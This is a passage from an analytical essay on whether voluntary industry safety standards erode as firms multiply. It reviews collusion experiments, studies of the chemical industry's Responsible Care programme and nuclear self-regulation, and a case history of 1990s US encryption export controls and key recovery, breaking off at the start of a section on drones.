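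Large groups also have more trouble punishing cheats. A firm can normally punish a cheat only by cutting its price or raising its output, which hurts every other firm as well (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014, *Institutional authority and collusion*). In *Collusion among many firms*, Roux and Thöni (2015) gave some players a way to punish a particular rival. This increased collusion in markets of two, four, six and eight firms, and beyond two firms the effect was stronger in larger markets. A safety scheme can have similar powers if it can expel a member or if a gatekeeper can refuse a member's products. Without these powers, firms may be able to respond to a violation only by abandoning the standard themselves.

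### Numbers or incentives?

Adding firms to an experimental market usually also changes how much each firm earns from cooperation and how much it can gain by cheating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate the effect of the number of firms from the effects of these incentives in an experiment with 360 participants, who chose output levels for 20 rounds.

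Some participants played the usual game, in which a firm's profit depends on the total output of its rivals. In that game, the benefit of colluding is 0.89 times the extra profit from cheating when there are two firms, but only 0.64 times when there are four. The others played a version in which profit depends on the rivals' average output, which keeps the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms. Hanaki and Masiliūnas also relabelled the choices so that the collusive output would not stand out as a round number.

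In the usual game, larger groups cooperated less, as in earlier experiments. Two-firm markets produced 2 per cent more than theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and four-firm markets produced 30 per cent more. In the adjusted game, output was within 2 per cent of the prediction for every group size, and the differences were not statistically significant. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the number of firms has no direct effect on the average level of collusion.

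This is important evidence against treating four firms as a natural limit, but even in the two-firm markets of the adjusted game, firms barely colluded on average, so there was little cooperation for additional firms to destroy. The result also covers no more than four firms. A detail of presentation, whether higher numbers on the screen stood for higher or lower output, affected behaviour more than group size did.

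Even if Hanaki and Masiliūnas are right, the entry of new firms can still undermine a safety standard because it usually changes incentives, for example by shrinking each firm's share of the gains from a good safety record. But if they are right, a scheme could also offset the effect of entry by making compliance cheaper or more rewarding.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) examines this kind of trade-off in a game resembling a weakest-link risk. Players in groups of two, four or ten chose repeatedly whether to cooperate. A player who cooperated earned $20 if everyone else did too, but $2 if anyone defected. A defector earned $29 if all the others cooperated and $11 otherwise. After each round, the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing.

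With these payoffs, cooperating makes sense only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that all the others will cooperate. A player with one partner therefore needs to be at least 33 per cent confident that the other will cooperate. A player with three partners needs to be about 69 per cent confident in each, since 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33.

In other sessions, cooperating cost $1 per round instead of $9, which lowers the required confidence to 33 per cent with three partners and 69 per cent with nine. If cooperation depends on this confidence, groups of four at the low cost should cooperate about as often as groups of two at the high cost, and groups of ten at the low cost about as often as groups of four at the high cost. The 252 participants' choices followed this pattern after the first round, but their first-round choices matched it less well. Cutting the cost of cooperating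 to one-ninth therefore offset a doubling of the group, or slightly more.

Vespa and colleagues also let some groups chat before the game. Where silent players cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time after the first round, those who had talked did so 80 per cent of the time. But when the experimenters changed the odds of the game continuing so that cooperation was barely worthwhile, talking did not produce successful cooperation. Talk evidently helps people trust each other to do something that already pays, which may be why it worked so well for Fonseca and Normann's students.

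### Groups of forty and a hundred

Economists have tested much larger groups with a different game, in which players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 such experiments with 1,908 people in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, a player received 50 tokens and could keep each one for a cent or put it in a group account. When a contributed token returned 0.30 cents to every member, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. When it returned 0.75 cents, group size made no discernible difference.

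Most of these students played for extra course credit over several weeks, but three groups of 40 played for cash in a single session. The cash groups contributed even more, so the use of course credit probably doesn't explain the result.

Olson's defenders could object that a return of 0.30 is unrealistically high for a large group, since Olson was concerned with cases where one person's contribution hardly matters. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues therefore tested much smaller returns in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, with 2,840 people, most of whom played in four connected German laboratories.

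| Group size | Return to each member per euro contributed | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 2 cents | 13.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 22.8% | 7.7% |

Raising the return from 2 cents to 4 nearly doubled contributions, while increasing the group from 60 to 100 raised them slightly. Weimann and colleagues think people respond to how obviously the group gains from cooperating. A group of 60 breaks even at a return of 1.7 cents and a group of 100 at 1 cent, so a return of 2 cents gives the larger group a much bigger gain.

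These experiments are strong evidence that size alone doesn't stop people from cooperating. They are less reassuring about safety standards. Contributions fell towards zero with repetition in the groups of 60 and 100, and a standard has to last longer than ten rounds. Partial cooperation also helps in this game, as it does with proportional risk, but it may do little against a weakest-link risk. In Isaac and colleagues' groups of 100, more than a third of players gave nothing in the last round, and everyone still benefited from what the rest gave. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues that is closer to the weakest-link case, because payoffs depended on the lowest effort anyone in the group chose. In that experiment, smaller groups were better at settling on high effort.

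### From students to companies

Experimenters decide how many players are in each market and whether the players can talk to each other, so they can be fairly sure what caused a change in behaviour. Researchers who study historical cases rarely can be, because prices, technology and regulation usually change at the same time as the number of producers grows.

But no one enters these markets once play has begun, so players in a four-firm market face the same three rivals throughout. When a safety standard erodes through entry, the market starts with a few firms and outsiders gradually join. This difference may matter a great deal, since Vespa and colleagues mention a 2006 experiment by Weber in which groups that grew gradually behaved differently from groups that were large from the start. The lasting effect of chat in Fonseca and Normann's markets also suggests that a group's history affects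 its later behavior, but the same four students were present throughout, and a newcomer who had missed the chat could have undercut them all.

The experiments also leave out much of what supports safety standards in practice. A computer program usually plays the customers, and it can't boycott a careless firm or pay more for a safe product. No regulator threatens to step in if cooperation fails, and no victim sues. Real standards might survive among more firms than these experiments suggest. However, hidden violations make standards harder to sustain as the number of firms grows, and players in most of these markets have no way to hide what they do.

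It is also uncertain whether managers behave like students. Hanaki and Masiliūnas report that in a 2014 study by Waichman and colleagues, collusion without communication was more common in two-firm markets than in three-firm markets, but the difference was not significant when managers played. Even experienced managers decide alone and for small stakes in a laboratory. In a company, engineers may insist on a safety test that the sales department wants to skip, and the board may overrule both.

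## Statistical studies of voluntary industry programmes

Companies have made joint promises about safety and pollution for decades, and economists have compared some of these promises with what the companies' plants later did. Much of this research concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's main trade association started in 1989.

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

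The association required every member to adopt Responsible Care. The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to pollution, but set no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste but could decide by how much, and King and Lenox note that a drive to save office paper might have satisfied the rule. Members assessed their own progress once a year. The association did not require outside verification of these assessments, and when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a company for falling short.

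Members made most of the industry's output by volume but were a small minority of its companies. King and Lenox's sample had roughly 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, leaving many non-members for comparison.

### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, US factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, from 3,606 plants. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they weighted each one by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its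 plants, weighted by size.

Between 1990 and 1996, the scores of Responsible Care members improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.4 points in companies' annual changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that relies on companies joining or leaving the programme during the period, which few did. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

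Comparing members of Responsible Care with non-members may understate the programme's benefits. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1989, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined. If so, it caused some of the non-members' improvement, which the comparison counts against it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their performance look worse than it was.

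A harder problem is that companies choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the changes anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant comes under the programme too, though nothing else about that plant has changed. If many plants come under the programme in this way, economists can estimate how membership itself affects pollution.

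Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this method and a related one to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't help it reduce pollution at another. That is debatable, but if the assumption is wrong, the error probably makes the programme look better than it was.

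The direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. The plausible values ranged from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Both versions rule out a large improvement. The earlier version also tested Dawson and Segerson's prediction that some participants cut their pollution while others free ride, and found that the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

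*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, covers 2,963 plants over the same years, with a similar correction for companies' choice to join. It found, however, that Responsible Care made accidents less likely. This is important counter-evidence, since accidents are closer to the subject of most safety standards than routine emissions are. One possible explanation is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every member, whereas few people notice when a plant's emissions gradually rise. If so, self-regulation should work better against conspicuous failures than against gradual ones.

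### Who joins

A voluntary programme may suffer from adverse selection, attracting the companies with the worst conduct because they gain most from appearing respectable. King and Lenox found some adverse selection in Responsible Care. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, but so were companies that polluted more than others of their size in the same branch of the industry. They estimated that a company with an average chance of membership, about 9 per cent, would have had a chance of about 12 per cent if its relative emissions had been one standard deviation higher.

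In the earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, a simple comparison showed that members' plants polluted roughly 20 per cent more per employee than other plants. After the correction for companies' choice to join, the difference was only 3 to 5 per cent and no longer statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore came from the kind of company that joined rather than from the effect of membership.

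Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that dirtier companies tended to join unless the programme had explicit penalties such as expulsion.

Adverse selection need not get worse over time. It would if clean companies left once they noticed the dirty ones among them, until only dirty ones remained, but King and Lenox found no sign of this from 1991 to 1996. The companies that joined or left were much like those that stayed.

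### Outside inspection

Responsible Care added outside checks only gradually. From 1994 members could request a visit from a team of chemical industry managers and local residents, and about half had done so by July 2000, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002). The team checked whether a company had a plan for events such as a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan would work. In 2002 an industry representative responded to Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification. Independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

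Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes that resemble Responsible Care before 2002, so their pollution results shouldn't be used as evidence against the later version. Certification makes it harder for firms to fake compliance, but it may do little to reduce emissions if the auditor only confirms that procedures exist.

Chemical distributors went further, and sooner. Their association started its own code in 1991. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier, and nine more after it made on-site audits compulsory in 1998. Nash attributes this strictness to the distributors' suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and the distributors preferred one standard audit to a different one from each supplier. Eighteen manufacturers also paid for tougher inspections,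 in which the inspector watches how workers unload a truck.

In this arrangement, a distributor that fails inspection by the manufacturers that supply it may have nothing to sell, whereas a manufacturer that leaves its own association still benefits from the association's lobbying. Responsible Care seems to have had more effect on members' business partners than inside members' own plants. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized chemical companies, all of which had begun to audit the safety of the firms that carried their products. However, Nash cites no measurements of whether distributors had fewer spills as a result, and calls for research on the question.

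### Why free riding doesn't end every programme

Responsible Care survived even though more than 1,300 companies in King and Lenox's sample stayed out and some members did little. Lenox tried to explain this in a later paper, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), which tests two hypotheses on ten years of chemical industry data.

One hypothesis is that members receive something outsiders don't, such as the trust of customers who look for the programme's logo. Staying out would then save money but forfeit the benefit, so free riding wouldn't be much of a problem. The second hypothesis, which the data favoured, is that the programme helps every company in the industry, members or not, and that members stay because they fear it would collapse without them.

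This fits models of partial participation, in which a core of firms sustains an agreement while others free ride. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures* (2002), similarly argues that large chemical companies designed and promoted Responsible Care because they expected to gain most of the goodwill, and that they tolerated free riders for the same reason. If so, the entry of many small companies might do little harm. A programme would be in more danger if its largest members lost so much market share that none considered its own participation essential.

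But a programme's survival is weak evidence that it works. One that requires little of its members can last for decades because they save hardly anything by leaving, and the pollution studies suggest that Responsible Care required little in its first decade.

### The threat of regulation

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett develop this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens have to spend time and money to campaign for a new law. If companies clean up enough on their own, the campaign is no longer worth the trouble, and the companies bear a lighter burden than the law would have imposed.

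To test this, the three economists used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of legislation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases more where membership was higher. The result supports the idea that the threat of a law can change companies' behaviour before the law exists. But members of these groups are also customers, neighbours and employees, so some of the effect may have come from pressure unrelated to legislation.

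Such a threat applies to every company in the industry, whether or not it has joined a voluntary programme. This may partly explain why chemical companies outside Responsible Care improved so quickly in the 1990s.

Prakash's evidence comes from a programme that the EPA ran itself, so it bears less directly on self-regulation. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to half of 1988 levels by 1995. It contacted nearly 10,000 facilities, and 13 per cent agreed. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 46.9 per cent, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 25.3 per cent. Prakash counts this as a success, but the agency had picked the 17 partly because companies could reduce them with existing methods, so releases of these chemicals might have fallen faster anyway.

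### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest success of industry self-regulation on record is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial US reactor is a member. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect each plant every few years. The institute shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses companies that do poorly. Those companies also pay more for insurance, because the operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

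Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that a serious accident at any one plant could end the whole industry. King and Lenox report his conclusion that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and they list several ways it differed from Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies. Government regulation limited competition between them, so a cautious operator didn't lose customers to a careless one. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. It had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

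Companies outside the institute could not undercut its members either, because running a reactor requires a federal licence. Of the five ways a standard can erode, the licence requirement rules out entry by companies that never join and makes resignation unattractive.

All these conditions were present from the start, so it is hard to know how much the small number of companies contributed. The group also had several dozen members, many more than the four or five at which silent cooperation broke down in the laboratory. Rees's verdict rests on a case study with no comparison group, because every operator joined. The government also tightened its own safety rules in the same years.

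### Do any of these studies isolate the number of firms?

None of these studies measures the effect of the number of producers. To do that, a researcher would need industries with similar programmes but different numbers of producers, or one industry in which the number changed while the programme stayed the same. The Responsible Care studies follow a single industry in which membership barely changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly every company tends to adopt a programme at the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The best statistical evidence therefore comes from industries where many companies stayed out, and these are probably the industries where self-regulation is weakest.

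Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had environmental codes, and that the chemical, oil and forestry industries, which had the best-known ones, were each dominated by a few very large companies. Such companies are more visible and can more easily afford to develop a code. These findings indirectly suggest that concentration helps a standard get started. But these industries also had terrible reputations, which may have mattered more.

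Large companies were much more likely to join Responsible Care, as one would expect if they had the most to gain from the industry's reputation. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant difference between the programme's effects on large and small members. Under the fixed-cost model, large members should have complied better, but they may have found that they could get the benefit merely by signing, as long as nobody checked.

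Responsible Care is also evidence against the idea that self-regulation erodes only when new producers enter. Its pollution results were poor from the start, when its members were large, established firms, and King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties. A small industry with the same rules might have done just as badly.

The only direct evidence on growth comes from WasteWise, a scheme the EPA set up in 1994 to help organisations produce less rubbish. Joining was free. Members had to set goals and report their results each year, but nothing happened to those that didn't, and in 1999 only about a fifth reported. For *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (2005), Delmas and Keller sent a questionnaire to all 947 members and received 106 replies. Members were less likely to report if they had joined because it was free, and more likely if their chief executive supported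 the scheme or if they wanted good relations with the EPA. Late joiners reported less than early ones. Delmas and Keller think newcomers had learned that nobody enforced the rules, and add that this is consistent with Olson's argument about large groups.

The WasteWise results weakly support an effect of numbers. Only the members that joined in 1999 differed significantly from the first entrants, and some of them may not have had a full year's results to report when the questionnaire went out that December. Members also came from many industries and included non-profit organisations, so most were not competing with each other and did not risk losing customers to members that broke their promises to recycle.

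## Case history: encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, almost all its users were military, and US law classed it as a munition, like tanks. By the 1990s, banks and software companies needed it too, and a growing number of firms outside the United States could supply it.

The US export controls were law, but one part of their history was voluntary. In 1996, dozens of firms promised to build government access into future products in return for easier exports.

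### Licences and key lengths

An encryption key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break than a 40-bit one. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a 1992 deal between the software company RSA Data Security, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The deal gave products with keys of up to 40 bits a quick route to export approval. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. Stronger products generally needed individual licences, which could take months and required the seller to name the final customer.

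The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. As Diffie and Landau explain, a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product. If it had sold a stronger version at home, foreign customers would also have known they were getting an inferior product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

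The Commerce Department's export office received 1,753 licence applications for encryption in fiscal year 1998 and denied 13, according to the 1999 edition of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. Companies that expected a refusal had probably stopped applying, which may be why there were so few denials.

### The bargain of 1996

The Clinton administration wanted strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with keys stored by federal agencies, but few people wanted one. The administration revised the idea in 1996 and renamed it key recovery, according to Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Private bodies would now hold the spare keys and release them to the authorities under a court order.

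Vice President Al Gore offered companies an incentive to cooperate, and the Federal Register (1996) published the terms that December. For two years, a company could export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery if it submitted a plan to develop or market products that had it. The company had to renew this permission every six months by showing that it had met the plan's milestones. After the two years, new products with keys longer than 40 bits would need key recovery. The pledge was voluntary, since a company could refuse and go on exporting 40-bit products, but export controls would still restrict its stronger products.

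The day after Gore's announcement, eleven companies formed the Key Recovery Alliance. Its founders included Apple, IBM, Sun, RSA and the parcel company UPS, according to Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996). RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, sounded unenthusiastic, calling export controls "a fact of life". By December another 29 companies had joined, according to an announcement circulated as *KRA_gak* (1996).

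The alliance registered its purposes with the Justice Department, and the Federal Register (1998) printed them. They included developing commercially acceptable ways to recover encrypted information and making different companies' systems work together. Checking whether members kept their promises to the government was not one of the alliance's purposes and remained the Commerce Department's job.

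According to the 1998 edition of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, 40 companies had submitted plans for key recovery products by about the autumn of 1997. The government had approved 32 of the plans and rejected none, but only eight companies had asked it to review an actual product.

Rodger (1998) reported in *Crypto crack-up* that by February 1998 more than 60 companies had made the pledge, but the alliance was backing away from what the government wanted. It had stopped developing ways to listen to encrypted telephone calls because businesses had little use for them. Its members also refused to build systems that handed over keys without telling the user. Telling users would have made key recovery much less useful to the police, who don't normally warn the people they wiretap. Stephen Walker, whose company Trusted Information Systems had pioneered key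 recovery, told Rodger, "We're building a system for the marketplace."

This is a case of dilution, since the standard became less demanding while the number of companies supporting it grew. But the pressure Rodger describes came from customers who didn't want the product, and there is no sign that new producers were undercutting the members.

The alliance's exact membership is hard to establish. Its first official list, in the Federal Register (1998), did not include RSA and named 14 companies, four of them by mistake, including Sun, one of the founders of 1996. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1998) added 20 companies, eight of them with foreign addresses, such as Baltimore Technologies in Ireland, Entrust in Canada and Toshiba in Japan. In December 1998 the alliance reported that Apple had left and four companies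 had joined, according to another notice of the same title in the Federal Register (1999). The four included the security company Network Associates. *NAI Back in Key Recovery Group* (1998) had reported its return a month earlier. If the corrected lists are complete, the alliance had 33 members at the end of 1998.

The foreign members are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which new producers stay outside a standard and undermine it. Baltimore and Entrust, which were among the Americans' main rivals, both joined. However, membership committed them to little by then, and let them influence technical standards that their customers might adopt.

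The government itself ended the bargain. In September 1998 Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without a plan for key recovery, and the rule changed on 31 December. Companies that had promised nothing now had the same right as those that had spent two years on key recovery, and the threat of a return to 40 bits was gone. Living Internet, a website on the history of the internet, attributes the alliance's end in 1999 to pressure from civil rights groups. The loss of both the reward and the threat seems at least as good an explanation.

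### Counting foreign products

American companies had long argued that the controls were futile because foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. The best-known evidence was *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999), a George Washington University study that counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. The researchers posted a call for information to online groups, searched trade magazines, buyers' guides and the web, and added what they found to a database that Trusted Information Systems had started in 1993.

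The researchers had an interest in the outcome. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates. But they published a list of the products, so sceptics could check it.

| Date of count | Foreign products | Foreign countries | US products |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 143 | not given | 133 |
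| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| June 1999 | 805 | 35 | not updated |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 304 |

The 1993 figures come from a software trade association, as reported by Jarvis and Martin. The number of foreign products multiplied between 1993 and 1997, but the number of American products grew faster, so the foreign share fell from 52 to 41 per cent. Some of the growth in both counts must reflect more thorough searching. For example, Mexico's count rose from one product to six by 1999 because the researchers found a single company that made five.

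Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, tried to repeat the 1999 survey. They compiled a list of about 600 products, mostly from suggestions by readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub for more. They found fewer foreign products than the 1999 survey had, even though knowledge of encryption had spread. Their explanation is that customers in 1999 often had to order software by post, whereas by 2016 anyone could download the same product from anywhere. The number of products can therefore fall while access gets easier. Both surveys missed products, and Schneier and colleagues were sure they could have found dozens more.

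The number of products is a poor measure of their quality. Of the 805 products in 1999, Hoffman and colleagues could confirm that 167 used methods stronger than the US government's 56-bit standard. They judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average. The Bureau of Export Administration thought American encryption was generally better, but conceded that few customers checked quality before buying and that most chose by price, features and advertised strength. If so, a foreign product could take business from an American one without being good.

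Market share matters as well as the number of products. The Bureau maintained that American companies dominated the world software market, especially in general-purpose programs with encryption built in. But some foreign companies were large. Check Point, an Israeli company, had 23 per cent of the market for firewalls (programs that guard a network) in 1997, though it adds only a handful of products to the count.

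Finally, several products may be copies of one open design. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, abandoned it in 2014. Schneier and colleagues found three successors built from its code, which they traced to France, Germany and Tanzania, and another 182 projects on GitHub that contained copies of it. Counting the successors as three products exaggerates how many groups could have designed such a program, but someone who wants to avoid one country's rules does have three suppliers to choose from.

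### Did foreign supply end the controls?

The controls loosened in stages. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, agreed to stop controlling encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits. On 16 September 1999 the US government announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. It published the new rules on 14 January 2000.

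The Wassenaar agreement relaxed some encryption controls but tightened those on mass-market software. Before it, member countries could allow exports of this software with keys of any length. The agreement set a limit of 64 bits, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) explains. Foreign producers' governments agreed to this limit after years of growth in the number of those producers.

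The 1999 survey came out three months before the September announcement, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* later described it as "arguably leading to changes". It can't have caused the retreat from key recovery, which Gore had announced nine months before the survey appeared. The government already knew about the 656 foreign products in the 1997 count, and cited them while denying that American dominance was in serious danger. The count then rose by less than a quarter, which seems too little to explain such a large policy change. The law also didn't require the government to respond to foreign supply. President Clinton had determined in 1996 that encryption exports could do harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products.

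Foreign supply did have a visible effect in online banking. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks could not get strong encryption in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft, so they bought it from Brokat, which soon had half of the European market for internet banking. The US government also gave way early on banking. In May 1997 it allowed exports of home banking software with keys of any length and no key recovery. This is what one would expect if outsiders were eroding the rule by taking business from American firms, but the Bureau's stated reason was that banks already had legal duties and a good record of giving investigators the information they were entitled to.

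Brokat grew because American companies could not sell strong encryption abroad, so the export restriction helped create the competition that critics then used as an argument against it. A voluntary standard could also help create competitors if it leaves customer demand unmet.

Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people in government, industry and campaign groups to find out what ended key recovery, and interviewed about a dozen of them in 2021. They concluded that the decisive factor was the industry's argument that it would lose foreign markets under the policy. Microsoft pressed this argument through trade associations. Stewart Baker, who had been the NSA's chief lawyer, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at whether it was true. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and had reputations to defend, but their accounts suggest that the prospect of foreign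 competition mattered more than the amount that existed. Lobbying and foreign supply are therefore not fully separate explanations, because the lobbyists' main argument would have been much weaker if there had been no foreign suppliers.

Online commerce strengthened the industry's case, because every company that wanted to take payments over the internet needed encryption. In 1998 the administration loosened the rules for one group of customers after another, including insurers, health organisations and online merchants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Congress considered several bills that would have loosened them further, but passed none.

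Key recovery could work only if most producing countries required it, but other governments also declined to help. In 1997 an OECD policy paper did not endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it outright. The main objections of the trade association CCIA included the lack of international agreement, high costs and the absence of customers.

The courts may also have contributed. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech protected by the US constitution. A judge in Washington dismissed a similar case. An appeals court agreed with the California judge in May 1999, four months before the announcement, so the timing fits this explanation about as well as it fits the one based on the survey. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees disagreed about how much the earlier rulings mattered. Richard George, a former NSA official,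 considered them the "main driver" of the end of key recovery. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the government's committee on encryption, said that the papers sent to the president never treated the cases as important to the decision.

The controls also failed to stop Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, which soon spread abroad even though its keys were far longer than the rules allowed. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. MIT Press meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) points out that even at the end of 1999, the rules exempted printed source code but controlled the same code in electronic form.

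The free release of PGP was not enough to end the controls, which lasted for years afterward. Most people found PGP too hard to use. Baker said that the NSA would happily have accepted a world in which only companies with revenues under $10 million wrote encryption software, because it expected small producers to make mistakes that it could exploit.

The NSA's attitude makes sense if it faced mostly a proportional risk. An agency that intercepts communications in bulk loses little when a few enthusiasts use PGP, but a lot when every browser has strong encryption. Police pursuing one careful terrorist face something closer to a weakest-link risk, and Schneier and colleagues argue that such a person can choose a foreign product. Foreign supply could therefore defeat the controls as a tool against terrorists years before it defeated them as a way to protect bulk interception.

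Key recovery might have failed even with very few producers, because many experts thought it dangerous. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, a group of cryptographers warned that widespread spare keys could make crime easier. Customers had good reason to avoid a product that other people could unlock. A safety standard that protects the buyer should be easier to sustain than key recovery.

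### What survived

The rules of January 2000 kept some export controls. Companies still had to submit most products for technical review before selling them abroad and report some sales afterwards. They needed a licence for many sales to foreign governments, and the general permission excluded seven countries, among them Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The government processed 37 per cent fewer licence applications in fiscal year 2000 than in the year before, but in under nine months it handled 680 requests to review products with strong encryption, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). In October 2000 the government let companies export to 23 countries, including all members of the European Union, as soon as they had notified it.

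The Bureau described the number of countries able to make highly sophisticated encryption as small in its 2000 report and as growing in its 2001 report. It still thought controls could work because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, but it acknowledged that open-source encryption was harder to control than proprietary products. A review requirement works best when a few known companies make most of what people use, even if many others could make it.

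Strict limits lasted more than six years after the 1993 count, which is good evidence that controls don't collapse as soon as outsiders can make the product. But the case doesn't show how many producers it takes for controls to collapse, because online commerce, the court cases and the lobbying all grew along with foreign supply. It is even weaker evidence about voluntary pledges, because companies had promised the government key recovery in exchange for a privilege, and the alliance was still gaining members in the month when the government stopped asking for key recovery.

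## Case history: drones

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, programmed its consumer models to stay out of restricted airspace, and governments agreed to limit exports of large drones that can carry weapons. Neither restraint was an agreement among companies like Responsible Care. But governments that export weapons face a temptation similar to the one firms face, because a government that refuses a sale may lose it to another.

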